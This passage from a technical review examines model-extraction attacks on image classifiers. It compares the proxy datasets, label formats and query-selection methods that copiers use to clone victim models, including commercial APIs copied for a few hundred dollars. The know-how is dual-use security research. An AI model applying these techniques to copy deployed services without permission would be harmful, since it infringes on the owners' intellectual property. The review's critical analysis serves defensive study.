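Many of the pairs in the transfer set made no sense to a human. When a class had no counterpart in the public data, the pictures the victim assigned to it had no evident connection to its name. The substitutes still did well on real examples of those classes, and their mistakes were often reasonable. One substitute classified a picture of Homer Simpson as Superman with a probability of 0.42, but its probability for Homer Simpson was almost as high, at 0.40.

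Researchers still use this procedure to test defences. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) sends ImageNet pictures to victims trained on the same object and bird datasets, and *CREDIT* (2026) uses random queries to represent a weaker but still realistic copier. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers and found that 49% used pictures from outside the victim's task, more than used any other kind of data. The method remains in use partly because it needs fewer queries. According to *DivQAT* (2025), newer methods that generate their own queries usually succeed too, but they need millions.

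### The reproduction, and what weakened the copies

Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, tested whether the threat was real. They rebuilt three of the four victims and added two more, one for 43 kinds of traffic sign and one for CIFAR-10. They sent the victims 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 100 from each class, and received soft labels. Victims and substitutes were again pretrained ResNet-34s.

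| Victim | Label overlap with ImageNet | Victim's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy | Relative accuracy | Relative accuracy in the original study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 42% | 74.6% | 72.2% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| CUBS200 | 1% | 77.2% | 70.9% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Diabetic5 | 0% | 71.1% | 53.5% | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Traffic signs | 0% | 98.1% | 94.8% | 0.97 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 94.6% | 88.2% | 0.93 | – |

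The new study reproduced the object and bird results. On the retina task, the new substitute was more accurate than the old one, but its accuracy relative to its victim's was lower because the new victim had improved even more. Atli and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the two victims labelling their transfer sets differently. The test sets also differed, with 21,278 scans in the new study and 1,000 in the original, so the two ratios are only loosely comparable.

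They then made copying harder in several ways, starting with the labels. The next table shows the results when the victim returned only its top class. The soft-label scores in this table differ from those in the earlier one by as much as 17 points, so its two columns can safely be compared with each other but not with the earlier table.

| Victim | Classes | Substitute with soft labels | Substitute with hard labels |
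|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 256 | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| CUBS200 | 200 | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Diabetic5 | 5 | 59.3% | 54.7% |

Atli and colleagues attribute the losses to the number of classes, since a single answer leaves out more when there are 200 alternatives than when there are five. The two largest losses fit this explanation, but CIFAR-10 does not. They describe its loss as low or zero, but their figures show a drop of 17.5 points. The loss on traffic signs, which have four times as many classes, was less than one point.

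Later work agrees that soft labels are better, and the review by Oliynyk and colleagues reports this result for every paper that compared the two kinds of label. The size of the effect is much less certain. With hard labels, the Caltech256 substitute kept 0.76 to 0.84 of its accuracy in the original study but only 0.61 here. Copycat CNN used only hard labels and still reached 98.6% of the victim's accuracy on nearly the same CIFAR-10 task, with 34 times as many pictures as Atli and colleagues sent. Sending more pictures may therefore make up for the lack of soft labels, though the two studies also used different networks and training procedures.

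Real services often return something in between. Atli and colleagues note that the image-recognition company Clarifai returned its top 10 classes and Google's service up to 20, out of more than 10,000 labels, and they expected this to make copying less effective. The loss might be small, judging by Orekondy and colleagues' results. Their substitute kept 91% of its accuracy with only the top two of Caltech256's 256 probabilities, 96% with the top five, and 99% when every probability was rounded to two decimal places. However, five classes out of 256 is a far larger share than 20 out of 10,000.

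The kind of picture mattered more than any of this. When Atli and colleagues sent retina scans to the other four victims, the substitutes scored between 3.9% and 41.9%, compared with 70.9% to 94.8% for ImageNet. Retina scans all look much alike, so the victim's answers to them contain little information about how it separates birds or traffic signs. This supports the word "diverse" in Orekondy and colleagues' conclusion. The results were also asymmetric, since ImageNet gave a partial copy of the retina classifier while retina scans gave very poor copies of the other classifiers.

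Even a diverse proxy dataset can cover some classes poorly. The CIFAR-10 victim put few ImageNet pictures in the classes "deer" and "horse", and the substitute fell furthest behind the victim on those two classes. It correctly classified 79% of horses, compared with 96% for the victim, and 84% of deer, compared with 95%. On each of the other eight classes, its accuracy was at least 92% of the victim's. Atli and colleagues suggest that a copier could add pictures for the underrepresented classes.

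The last change was to the network design. Using a different pretrained network for the substitute, VGG16, had a modest cost. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 90.1% on traffic signs and from 88.2% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10. Much larger losses appeared when the victim was a small network that its makers had trained from scratch:

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | ResNet-34 substitute | VGG16 substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
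| Traffic signs, five layers | 91.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-10, nine layers | 84.5% | 61.4% | 64.7% |

Atli and colleagues list mismatched architectures among the attack's limits, but in this comparison the small victims also lacked the pretraining that the ResNet-34 victims shared with their substitutes. Switching to VGG16 made the attack only modestly worse, which suggests that architecture alone is not the main cause. Orekondy and colleagues had also found that ResNet-34 and VGG-16 could copy each other about equally well. In their tests, larger substitutes did better. The old and simple AlexNet did worst, and the much deeper ResNet-101 and DenseNet-161 did best.

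*Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2023) revised that finding after testing commercial services. The substitute's architecture had a limited effect, more advanced designs did not reliably help, and pretraining mattered more than complexity. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend choosing a substitute to suit the complexity of the copier's data rather than to match the victim's design.

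### Shared classes and included data

Label overlap turns out to predict these results poorly. Traffic signs and retina scans both have an overlap of zero with ImageNet, yet one substitute reached 0.97 of the victim's accuracy and the other 0.75. Caltech256, with 42%, did no better than traffic signs. For rooms the order is even reversed. OpenImages shares 6% of the room classes and ImageNet 15%, but OpenImages gave the better substitute, with 69.9% against 66.5%. (The test set had only about 1,300 pictures, so chance may account for some of that difference.)

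The zero overlap reported for CIFAR-10 is less informative. Atli and colleagues found no labels shared with ImageNet, but they acknowledge that ImageNet contains the same families of classes. Orekondy and colleagues also count a class as shared if it is a type of the victim's class. CIFAR-10 has a dog class and ImageNet has breeds such as the Maltese, so under this rule the overlap would be well above zero.

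Most of the substitutes' accuracy came from classes missing from ImageNet. Only two of the 200 bird species occur there, and the test pictures are spread roughly evenly over the species, so a substitute that recognized only those two, even perfectly, would score about 1%. The actual substitute scored 68.0%. For rooms, the ten shared classes could account for at most about 15%, and the substitute scored 66.5%. Orekondy and colleagues also scored shared and missing classes separately for Caltech256 and Indoor67. They found that the substitutes did better on the shared classes, but still reported performance above 70% on the missing ones.

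Traffic signs show that Knockoff Nets can work well even when the proxy dataset doesn't closely resemble the private data, at least if the victim is pretrained. *D-ADD* describes the method as strong if the two datasets are close in meaning or distribution, a common qualification that now looks too strict. It is harder to say why retina scans fared so much worse. Doctors grade them by small lesions and damaged blood vessels, which everyday photographs don't contain. Orekondy and colleagues also observed that their retina victim gave confident answers to every picture, and a soft label that puts nearly all its probability on one class gives the copier little more information than a hard label would.

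Including the private data in the pool also made little difference. On birds, accuracy was 68.3% with the pool that contained the private photographs and 68.0% with ImageNet alone, a difference of about 17 test pictures out of 5,800. This might be a poor test of inclusion, because the pool contained many other birds. Retina scans are a better test, because neither ImageNet nor OpenImages has a class for them. About 900 of the 60,000 random draws would have been the owner's own scans, but accuracy rose only from 47.7% to 48.9%, or 12 more correct answers out of 1,000, which is within the range of chance. On rooms, the pool did worse than OpenImages alone.

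Orekondy and colleagues tested the same point directly by varying how much of the private data the pool contained, from 1% to 100%. With random queries, the substitutes performed about equally well throughout. This is unsurprising because no victim's private data made up more than about 1.6% of the pool.

### Commercial services

Both original studies also copied a real service, and their results support different conclusions. Correia-Silva and colleagues chose Microsoft's Azure Emotion API, which classified facial expressions. They used its cheaper tier, in which the customer specifies where the face is. They marked the whole of each ImageNet or COCO picture as a face, and the service still returned labels. Labelling all 3.4 million pictures took almost four days and cost $342.07.

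| Source of the answers | Accuracy on the test faces | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Emotion API | 35.1% | – |
| Substitute from unrelated pictures | 34.1% | 0.973 |
| Substitute from task images | 35.4% | 1.008 |
| Substitute from both | 34.8% | 0.992 |

The 97.3% has become the headline result, but it is weak evidence of a faithful copy. The service itself was wrong on about two thirds of the test faces, and two models with accuracies this low could have the same score while being right about entirely different pictures. Measuring how often the copy and the service gave the same answer would have settled the question, but the study reports only accuracy. There is some reason to expect that agreement was much lower than 97.3%. Across 180 attack configurations against CIFAR-10 classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues found that substitutes reproduce a victim's correct answers far better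 than its mistakes, and the Azure service made many mistakes on these faces. However, their victims were over 90% accurate, so the result may not carry over exactly.

Labelling the 65,660 task images, which included altered copies of the originals, cost $6.57 and took under two hours. They produced a slightly more accurate substitute than the unrelated images did, for about a fiftieth of the price.

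Orekondy and colleagues copied a service that describes facial characteristics, for about $30 in queries. This result often appears beside their ImageNet experiments, but they sent face photographs rather than ImageNet pictures, because the service returned results only when it found a face and other pictures would have wasted money. They used either CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, or faces cut out of OpenImages. The copies reached 0.76 to 0.82 of the service's performance on test sets of about 5,000 pictures. The more varied OpenImages faces gave 0.82 on both test sets, and a larger network brought no clear improvement. The researchers built the test labels by screening the service's answers, so these scores come closer to measuring agreement with the service than the Azure figures do.

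Liang and colleagues directly measured how often their copies agreed with newer services that recognise emotions. With queries and test pictures from the same collection of faces, agreement ranged from 63.53% for Amazon's service to 83.98% for Microsoft's. They suggest that the spread may come from differences in the private data, in the processing of inputs and outputs, and in the classes themselves, since Amazon used eight emotions and the others used seven. Of the four face collections they used to copy Amazon's service, the one that gave the highest agreement gave the lowest accuracy. The copiers had pictures of the right kind, so a commercial service can be hard to copy even without relying on an unrelated proxy dataset.

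## How much the resemblance matters

ImageNet and OpenImages are both broad collections of photographs, so swapping one for the other hardly tests whether a proxy dataset needs to resemble the private one. A stronger test is to query the same victim model with datasets ranging from its own training data to pure noise.

### One victim, several proxy datasets

Truong and colleagues ran this test on two victim models. One classifies CIFAR-10 pictures of animals and vehicles, and the other reads digits in small colour photographs from SVHN (Street View House Numbers). The copier received soft labels and could send at most 50,000 different pictures.

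The experiment tests the third axis described earlier by using proxy datasets that differ from the private data in input format, content or class balance. Truong and colleagues changed only the balance by sending the victim model trained on house numbers pictures of just five of the ten digits. To change the format, they used MNIST's handwritten digits, which are grey and slightly smaller. They enlarged these and copied the grey values into all three colour channels so that the victims would accept them.

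| What the copier sends | Copy of the CIFAR-10 victim (victim: 95.5%) | Copy of the SVHN victim (victim: 96.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | – |
| SVHN | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| SVHN, five digits only | – | 96.1% |
| MNIST | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

The quality of a copy of the CIFAR-10 victim depends heavily on the proxy dataset. Copies range from nearly perfect to no better than guessing, with the worst scoring the 10% expected by chance among ten classes.

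The copy scores only 1.7 points lower with CIFAR-100 than with the private data. Truong and colleagues attribute this to both datasets coming from TinyImages. The images were therefore collected and shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels in the same way. They also show similar things. CIFAR-100 has no class for dogs or large trucks, but it has wolves, foxes, buses and pickup trucks. A copier who doesn't know where the private data came from would be lucky to find a public dataset this close to it.

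The choice of data matters much less for the house-number victim. A copy made with pictures of animals and vehicles came within 0.3 points of the one made with the private data, and a copy made with noise reached 84.1%. Truong and colleagues suggest that reading digits is a simpler task, so a network can learn the necessary features from almost any input. A few strokes and their arrangement define a digit, and many kinds of picture contain edges that shift the victim's output towards one digit. Telling a cat from a dog depends on combinations of fur, ears and muzzle that noise will practically never produce.

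That explanation is plausible but untested. A copier also learns nothing from noise if the victim gives nearly the same answer to all of it, and Truong and colleagues don't report how the answers were distributed across the classes. Nayak and colleagues' students learned much more from noise once the teacher's answers covered all the classes. Some of the difference between the two victims might therefore come from lopsided answers rather than the difficulty of the task.

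### Which of the three differences matters

The house-number results come closest to separating the three differences. Leaving out half of the digits led to a loss of 0.2 points, changing the content to a loss of 0.3, and using handwritten digits to a loss of 6.8. The handwritten digits, from MNIST, match the subject but not the style, since they are clean white strokes on black with none of the colour, shadow and clutter of a street photograph. They did worse than pictures of a different subject in the right style.

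The small loss from the missing digits is surprising, because when Nayak and colleagues left classes out of a CIFAR-10 transfer set, the student showed no sign of learning them. SVHN may be a special case. Its pictures often include parts of neighbouring digits, so the copier probably still sent some images showing parts of the digits that were supposed to be absent.

For the CIFAR-10 victim, the effects of the differences can't be separated. CIFAR-100 changes both the content and the classes. Truong and colleagues also list SVHN as differing from CIFAR-10 in format, although both contain 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures. They don't list this difference when they send CIFAR-10 pictures to the SVHN victim.

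House-number pictures produce a poor copy of the CIFAR-10 victim (66.6%), but CIFAR-10 pictures produce an excellent copy of the house-number victim (96.0%). The total variation distance between two datasets is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference by itself. The variety of the pictures sent or the difficulty of the victim's task must also matter, but this comparison can't separate the two because the more varied pictures were sent to the victim with the easier task.

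To vary the resemblance gradually, Truong and colleagues blended each private picture with a public one, pixel by pixel:

x = (1 − λ) · private + λ · public

At λ = 0 the copier sends only CIFAR-10 pictures, at λ = 1 it sends only house numbers or handwritten digits, and in between it sends blends of the two. The copy's accuracy fell as λ rose, which fits the idea that resemblance matters. However, each blend is a faded private picture with another picture laid over it, and no public collection contains such images. Replacing a growing share of whole pictures would have been closer to a copier's real situation.

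Truong and colleagues conclude that success depends largely on how complex the victim's task is, and that similarity to the private data is critical for complex tasks. They also suspect that copying a CIFAR-10 model with a good proxy dataset may cost nearly as much as training one from scratch, but they give no cost figures. This suspicion seems too pessimistic for their own best case, because CIFAR-100 is free to download and the victim model supplies the labels.

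### Digits that do worse than noise

In *MAZE*, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) copied four victim models with proxy datasets as a baseline for their own method, which generates queries. The victims returned soft labels, and the copies started from random weights. The last column shows the results for patterned noise, in which neighbouring pixels tend to have the same value.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Proxy dataset | Copy's accuracy (relative) | Copy from patterned noise (relative) |
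|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 91.04% | MNIST digits | 47.26% (0.52) | 62.91% (0.69) |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.25% | CIFAR-10 | 92.77% (0.97) | 51.86% (0.54) |
| Traffic signs | 97.43% | CIFAR-10 | 89.86% (0.92) | 38.38% (0.39) |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | CIFAR-100 | 82.56% (0.89) | 10.17% (0.11) |

Kariyappa and colleagues attribute the poor copy of the clothing victim to the visual difference between digits and clothes. (They also give the copy's relative accuracy as 0.41 in one passage, but 0.52 matches the measured accuracies.) Noise looks even less like clothing and yet worked better, so visual difference can't fully explain the result. The format can't explain it either, because both datasets consist of grey 28-by-28-pixel images in ten classes. A more likely problem is that handwritten digits are all so alike. They are thin bright lines on an empty background, without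 the large grey areas that distinguish a coat from a dress, whereas patterned noise at least contains patches of many shapes. Retina scans failed in a similar way when Atli and colleagues sent them to victims trained on birds and traffic signs.

The clothing result also suggests that a poor proxy can do serious harm even when the task is easy. Fashion-MNIST has only ten classes, and a small, old-fashioned network reaches 91% accuracy on it, but the copy still lost almost half of that accuracy.

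Two of these experiments nearly repeat ones by Truong and colleagues, but the scores differ. With CIFAR-100 pictures, the copy of the CIFAR-10 victim has a relative accuracy of 0.98 in Truong and colleagues' study and 0.89 in the other, although both used about 50,000 pictures and soft labels. With noise, the copy of the house-number victim has 0.87 and 0.54, respectively. The networks, training settings and kind of noise all differed. Truong and colleagues also tried several temperatures and learning schedules, which may partly explain their higher scores. A ten-point gap between proxy datasets tested in different papers therefore shows little about the datasets.

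### Is harder data better?

*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk et al.) compares proxy datasets for the same task, with the number of queries held fixed. The three victim models were CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only the top class. The attacker queried them with CIFAR-10 itself, CINIC-10 (a larger collection with the same ten classes), or images that the generator Stable Diffusion made from short descriptions such as "cat photo". The table gives the accuracy of pretrained ResNet-18 substitutes for one victim, a ResNet-34 that was trained from random weights and scored 93.6%.

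| Queries | CIFAR-10 (private data) | CINIC-10 | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.3% | 71.3% | 66.1% |
| 5,000 | 89.1% | 82.2% | 69.4% |
| 10,000 | 92.0% | 84.8% | 73.7% |
| 20,000 | 93.4% | 87.3% | 76.3% |
| 45,000 | 95.3% | 89.4% | 77.1% |

Oliynyk and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two columns to how complex the copier's data is compared with the private data. They hold back 5,000 of the copier's pictures and compare how often the substitute agrees with the victim on these and on the CIFAR-10 test set. Lower agreement on the held-back pictures means the copier's data is more complex. With 45,000 CINIC-10 queries, the substitute agreed with the victim on 77.9% of the held-back pictures and 89.6% of the test pictures, so CINIC-10 counts as more complex. Generated pictures count as simpler, with figures of 92.9% and 77.3%. A copier who can check only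 against their own pictures would underestimate the agreement of the CINIC-10 copy by about 12 points and overestimate that of the copy made with generated pictures by about 16.

They summarise this by saying that attacks are more effective when the copier's data is more complex than the private data. Their table contradicts the literal claim, because the private data beat CINIC-10 at every budget for all three victims. They did find that the more complex of two substitutes for the private data worked better than the simpler one.

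Even that rests on only two datasets, which differ in more than complexity. CINIC-10 contains real photographs, as CIFAR-10 does, while the generated pictures lacked variety, as Oliynyk and colleagues noticed. The description "bird photo" produced birds of the same size and colour until they named some thirty kinds of bird. The measure also can't distinguish complex pictures from merely unfamiliar ones, since the held-back pictures would also be hard to predict if the victim model's outputs were erratic on unfamiliar inputs.

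The CINIC-10 transfer set may also have included some of the victim's training data. CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10's 60,000 pictures with 210,000 shrunken ones from ImageNet, and the paper doesn't mention removing the CIFAR-10 pictures. If they were left in, a random sample of 45,000 would contain about 10,000 of them, most from the victim's training data. There is some reason to think they were removed, since 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures alone gave 92.0% and the full CINIC-10 transfer set gave only 89.4%. If they weren't removed, the ImageNet part of CINIC-10 is a worse proxy than the table suggests.

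The clearest result is that, for each of the three victims, 10,000 private pictures produced a better copy than 45,000 pictures from CINIC-10. More queries helped much less with the generated pictures, and for a victim that had started from ImageNet weights, accuracy fell from 72.0% at 5,000 queries to 69.0% at 20,000. More pictures seem to add little once they repeat what is in earlier ones.

### A test on medical pictures

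These victim models all recognise everyday things. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, tried a medical model that classifies microscope images of bowel tissue from the PathMNIST dataset. They sent it images from TinyImageNet and from TissueMNIST, a set of kidney-cell images.

The copies' accuracy was 37.06% with soft labels and 40.15% with hard labels in the paper's text, but 34.69% and 36.32% in its table. A later experiment starts from the copy at 36.32%, which suggests the table is correct. The victim's accuracy was 85.72%, and guessing among the nine tissue types would give about 11%. On either set of figures, the copies achieved only about a third of the victim's improvement over guessing.

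Wang and Luan read this as evidence that copying can recover meaningful behaviour even when the data is very different. The copies did learn something, but they would be useless for diagnosis. It is also hard to say how much of the failure comes from the proxy datasets, because the experiment has no copy made with the private pictures for comparison. Hard labels did better than soft ones, contrary to nearly all earlier work, which suggests that the training was far from ideal. The victim was also unusual, because its training data had been deliberately corrupted in an earlier stage of the study, which lowered its accuracy from 93.64%.

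The choice of TissueMNIST shows how misleading a shared subject can be. PathMNIST and TissueMNIST both contain microscope pictures of human tissue, but PathMNIST's pictures are of stained tissue in pink and purple, while TissueMNIST's are of single cells in grey.

### Variety or similarity?

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from experiments like these. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy and colleagues concluded that any large and diverse set of images makes a good transfer set. Truong and colleagues consider similarity critical for complex tasks, and Kariyappa and colleagues say that proxy attacks become ineffective without representative data, citing a discussion in *Knockoff Nets* for support.

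Some of the disagreement is about how to describe the proxy data. Kariyappa and colleagues give CIFAR-100 as an example of data that is similar in meaning to CIFAR-10. In *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) take 40 or 10 CIFAR-100 classes that don't overlap with CIFAR-10 and call them "unrelated proxy samples". A good copy made with CIFAR-100 can therefore count as evidence for or against the need for similarity, depending on which description is used.

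The experiments behind the two lessons also took place under different conditions:

| | Evidence for variety | Evidence for similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Objects, birds, rooms, traffic signs | CIFAR-10, clothing |
| Proxy datasets | ImageNet, OpenImages | Mostly small sets with one subject, such as digits |
| Starting weights | Pretrained on ImageNet | Random, where the papers specify them |
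| Pictures | Ordinary photographs | 28 or 32 pixels wide |

Each of these conditions could favour its side. A pretrained substitute already recognises fur and feathers, so it mainly has to learn from the transfer set which class the victim assigns to them. A substitute with random weights also has to learn the features from the proxy pictures, and it can't learn to recognise fur from pictures of house numbers. Larger photographs also contain more detail per query.

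A more basic problem is that the failed proxies in the right-hand column were both unlike the private data and low in variety, so either property could explain the failures. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 pictures, but they also vary little. Sorting the results by both properties partly separates the two explanations. The numbers are relative accuracies, with two given where both studies ran the experiment.

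| | Similar to the private data | Unlike the private data |
|---|---|---|
| Varied pictures | CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10: 0.98, 0.89; CINIC-10 for CIFAR-10: 0.96 | CIFAR-10 for house numbers: 1.00, 0.97; CIFAR-10 for traffic signs: 0.92 |
| Monotonous pictures | Handwritten digits for house numbers: 0.93; generated pictures for CIFAR-10: 0.82 | House numbers for CIFAR-10: 0.70; handwritten digits for clothing: 0.52; handwritten digits for CIFAR-10: 0.39 |

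Varied pictures worked well whether or not they resembled the private data, and monotonous ones worked worse even when they showed the right subject. This suggests that variety is the first requirement. The evidence is weakest for varied but dissimilar pictures (the upper right corner), because the victim models there classified digits and traffic signs, which have simple, standard shapes. None of these studies tried such a collection on a harder victim with small pictures and random starting weights.

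Similar data still reduces the number of queries needed. Oliynyk and colleagues collected published results on CIFAR-10 classifiers that return only the top class. At 10,000 to 12,000 queries, copies made with unrelated pictures agreed with their victims on 64% to 75% of test pictures, compared with 86% for CINIC-10 and 92% for the private data in their own tests. The victims and methods differed, so the exact gaps are uncertain. With enough queries, unrelated pictures can even produce the better copy. They did for Correia-Silva and colleagues' object classifier, but Oliynyk and colleagues point out that the copier sent about 3.4 million unrelated pictures and only 269,000 from the victim's own subject.

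Pretraining seems to reduce the loss from using a poor proxy, but not eliminate it. Against the pretrained victim in Oliynyk and colleagues' study, a pretrained ResNet-18 lost 4.0 points when CINIC-10 replaced the private data and 21.6 points when generated images did. A smaller network with random starting weights lost 8.7 and 39.1 points respectively. The two networks also differ in design, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap between them.

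The retina scans are still the strongest evidence that proxy data must resemble the private data. ImageNet is as varied as public collections get, but it lacks images of lesions, and its variety did not make up for that, even with pretrained networks and full soft labels.

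## Choosing which public images to send

With 60,000 queries, a copier can send only about one in twenty of ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures. Choosing them at random wastes many queries on pictures that reveal little, such as cars sent to a bird classifier. Most selection rules in model stealing come from *active learning*, the study of how to pick examples when each label costs money. But an active learner's pool usually consists of pictures from the task itself, while in model stealing most of the pool may be irrelevant. An uncertain prediction could therefore come from a picture on the border between two sparrow species or from an irrelevant picture, such as one of a sofa.

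The copier also has to choose each picture before seeing the victim's answer to it, because getting the answer uses up a query. The copier can base the choice only on the victim's answers to earlier pictures and the substitute's own predictions, which use no queries.

### Learning from the victim's earlier answers

Besides random sampling, Orekondy and colleagues tested an adaptive method that arranges the public pictures' existing labels as the leaves of a tree. For ImageNet, they grouped the 1,000 labels under 30 broader headings by visual similarity, as measured by a pretrained network. Each label and heading has a preference score H. The method starts at the top of the tree and picks branches at random, with probabilities proportional to e^H, until it reaches a label. It then sends the victim model pictures with that label and computes a reward r from the model's outputs.

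The scores change according to whether r is above or below the recent average reward r̄. With π for an option's current probability and α for the step size, the standard rule is:

chosen label: H ← H + α(r − r̄)(1 − π)

every other label: H ← H − α(r − r̄)π

Suppose there are only two labels, "junco" and "sofa", each with a score of 0 and therefore a probability of 0.50. The method draws "junco" and gets a reward 0.4 above average. With a step size of 1, the score for "junco" rises to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the score for "sofa" falls to −0.2. The probability of drawing "junco" next time is e^0.2 / (e^0.2 + e^−0.2), or about 0.60. The paper has a plus sign in the second line, which must be a mistake, because both scores would then rise to 0.2 and the probabilities would never change. The step size is one divided by the number of times the method has drawn the label, so later rewards count for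 less.

Orekondy and colleagues tried three rewards, which the earlier picture of an espresso machine can illustrate. The victim gave the picture probabilities of 0.70 for kitchen, 0.20 for bar, 0.08 for office and 0.02 for garage.

- *Certainty* is the gap between the top two probabilities, here 0.50. A confident answer suggests that the picture resembles the private data.
- *Diversity* adds up the amounts by which each class exceeds its recent average. If recent answers averaged 0.25 for every class, the reward is 0.45. If they averaged 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, it is only 0.10, because the copier has already seen plenty of kitchens.
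- *Loss* is the cross-entropy between the victim's answer and the substitute's, which was 1.057 for the untrained substitute. It favours pictures that the substitute still gets wrong.

Rewarding certainty is the opposite of the usual advice in active learning, which is to query uncertain examples. Orekondy and colleagues also tried rewarding the victim's uncertainty, but this did worse because it led to irrelevant images.

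### Selection pays most when the private data is in the pool

The table gives relative accuracy after 60,000 queries, with random sampling first and adaptive selection second.

| Victim | Pool that includes the private data | ImageNet | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 (objects) | 0.97 → 1.05 | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.93 → 0.94 |
| CUBS200 (birds) | 0.89 → 0.98 | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.86 → 0.92 |
| Indoor67 (rooms) | 0.91 → 1.02 | 0.89 → 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.94 |
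| Diabetic5 (retina scans) | 0.84 → 0.83 | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.81 → 0.82 |

Including the private bird photographs in the pool barely helped random sampling, but with selection it raised the copy's relative accuracy to 0.98, compared with 0.91 for ImageNet alone. Selection also needed only 10,000 queries to reach the accuracy that random sampling reached with 60,000. So including private data helps when selection can find it, which also tightens the guarantee that inclusion gives.

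The copies of the bird and room classifiers even beat those made from the private photographs alone, by 4.4 and 1.9 points. There are far fewer private bird photographs than queries, so the copier can use the remaining queries to send other useful pictures. Orekondy and colleagues found that the method sometimes chose pictures from a richer public source over the private one. For the object classifier, for example, it took pictures of ladders from OpenImages.

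But their set-up made the private data unusually easy to find. The top branches of the tree were the source datasets, so all the private bird photographs were on one branch. The method also starts with every label equally likely, and the bird dataset supplies 200 of the pool's 2,129 labels but only 0.27% of its pictures. About 9% of the first draws would therefore be private bird photographs, more than 30 times the share under random sampling. Equal label weights make private retina scans harder to find at first, because only five labels cover about 34,000 scans. They would make up 0.23% of the first draws, compared with 1.6% under random sampling.

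Orekondy and colleagues instead blame the retina victim's uniformly confident predictions, which mean the certainty reward can't distinguish good queries from bad ones. Both explanations are plausible. A third experiment that drew all labels equally often, without any learning, could have tested which is right. Their no-reward baseline doesn't do this, because it samples pictures rather than labels.

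ImageNet is a cleaner test of the learning itself, since its labels have roughly equal numbers of pictures. With ImageNet, selection gained 0.8 points on objects, 1.7 on birds and 3.4 on rooms, but lost 3.1 on retina scans. Some of that loss may be chance, but it still contradicts the paper's statement that selection improved results consistently for all the victims. The comparison also favours selection slightly, because Orekondy and colleagues used the combination of rewards that had worked best in each setting. They used certainty alone when the pool included the private data, and all three rewards otherwise. A real copier wouldn't know which setting applied and would have no private test pictures to check.

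Researchers still use the method as a standard attack. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* runs it with a public software library and a reward based on loss.

### Choosing by doubt and by spread

A copier can also choose pictures without the label tree, by using the substitute to identify those it has difficulty classifying. Pal, Gupta and colleagues built an attack on this idea in *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and published it as *ActiveThief* in 2020. With a budget of 20,000 queries, the copier sets aside 4,000 random pictures for checking progress and trains a first substitute on another 2,000. It then sends 1,400 more pictures in each of ten rounds. In each round, the current substitute labels every unsent picture in the pool, and a selection rule uses those labels to pick the next batch. The copier sends the batch to the victim and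 trains a new substitute on all the training data collected so far.

They compared four rules:

- *Uncertainty* picks the pictures with the highest entropy, −Σ qₖ ln qₖ, where q is the substitute's list of probabilities. A list of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 has an entropy of 1.28, while 0.65, 0.22, 0.10 and 0.03 has 0.95, so the first picture goes to the victim sooner.
- *K-center* aims for spread. It repeatedly picks the picture whose list is furthest from the nearest list already in the transfer set.
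- The *adversarial* rule picks pictures whose predicted class the copier can flip with the smallest change, which places them near a boundary between classes.
- The *combined* rule takes a large group of such boundary pictures and uses K-center to choose a varied subset. This avoids spending a batch on near-duplicates.

The pool contained 100,000 downscaled ImageNet images, and the victim models returned only the top class for each query. The table shows how often the substitute models agreed with the victims on the private test sets.

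| Victim | 10,000 queries: random | 10,000 queries: combined rule | 30,000 queries: random | 30,000 queries: combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 91.6% | 95.4% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Clothing | 62.4% | 73.5% | 71.6% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.8% | 61.5% | 76.8% | 78.4% |
| Traffic signs | 67.7% | 70.8% | 83.8% | 86.7% |

Selecting images gave a large gain only on the clothing task, where 30,000 well-chosen pictures came within a point of the 84.2% reached with the whole pool. On the other three tasks, the gain at 30,000 queries was between one and three points. Gains that small are hard to distinguish from noise, since the combined rule's score on clothing fell from 83.2% to 80.8% when the budget rose from 20,000 to 25,000 queries. Uncertainty alone was the least reliable rule, scoring below random choice in 6 of 20 comparisons.

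Pal and colleagues' much larger headline figure, a 4.70-fold improvement in agreement on image tasks, compares selected ImageNet pictures with random noise. Randomly chosen ImageNet pictures already improve on noise by a factor of about 4.5, so nearly all the improvement comes from using real photographs.

The form of the victim model's outputs also mattered more than the choice of images. At 10,000 queries, soft labels raised the best result from 64.2% to 77.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.7% to 86.9% on traffic signs. No selection rule improved results by nearly as much on either task.

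Selection helped somewhat more consistently on text. Pal and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences to copy four text classifiers. At 30,000 queries, the better of uncertainty and K-center selection beat random selection by 1.6 to 3.7 points on three of them. On the fourth, which sorts questions by type, K-center raised agreement from 60.4% to 71.8%, though that test set had only about 500 questions.

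### Letting several substitutes vote

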